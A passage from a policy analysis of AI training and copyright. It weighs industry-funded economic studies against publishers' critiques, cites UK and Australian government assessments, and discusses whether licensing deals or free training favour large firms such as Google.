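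Douzenis also cites earlier research in which countries with more permissive copyright rules produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures a month. These differences are large, but they concern where companies do their work, and a country can gain AI companies from its neighbours without any increase in innovation worldwide. Counts of patents and ventures also don't measure any losses to authors and musicians. Douzenis accepts that governments still have to consider creators' interests.

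A similar study by Implement Consulting Group, commissioned by Google and the trade group CCIA Europe, estimated that changes to Europe's copyright rules could put €600 billion a year at risk. Part of that total comes from slower adoption of AI by other businesses, but adoption depends on many factors other than training data.

Publishers have criticised this kind of research in Britain. They hired the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to review three industry studies. It found that none showed that a broad exception would produce net economic growth, according to the News Media Association's *Big Tech 'Fantasy Economics' Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law Will* (2026). CCIA, the trade group behind one of the three, replied in *Oliver & Ohlbaum's attack on UK AI sector research* (2026) that the studies were meant to measure narrower things, such as the effect on AI investment. That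 is a fair defence, but it also means that a government shouldn't treat the studies as a full account of costs and benefits.

Governments without a stake in either side's research have been less alarmed about licensing. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* predicts that the licensing market will grow even if the law stays the same, but warns that the outcome depends heavily on other countries' rules. Australia's Productivity Commission, an official body that usually favours lighter regulation, preferred licensing to a new copyright exception, according to *Watchdog backs copyright licensing for Australian AI* (Lagonsin, 2026).

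### Whether licensing would entrench the largest companies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's concern that only the largest companies could afford licences is well founded if the price is a fixed sum. Alphabet could easily pay $3 billion for books, but that bill would bankrupt almost any start-up. The concern is weaker if the price depends on revenue, as in India's proposal, or if small developers can license a few thousand books at a time.

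Private deals can also shut out competitors. In July 2024, a few months after Google made a paid deal with Reddit, 404 Media found that smaller search engines could no longer show recent Reddit posts, while Google still could. Reddit said this had nothing to do with the deal, and that it was blocking crawlers whose owners wouldn't make promises about AI use.

But free training doesn't put everyone on an equal footing either, because search gives Google an advantage. A publisher loses almost nothing by blocking a start-up's crawler, but it would lose most of its search traffic by blocking Google's search crawler. So Google keeps collecting pages that its competitors can't. Publishers can use Google-Extended to limit what Google may do with those pages, but only if they know about it. The CMA hopes its new rules will reduce Google's advantage, and the European Commission is investigating whether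 that advantage is lawful.
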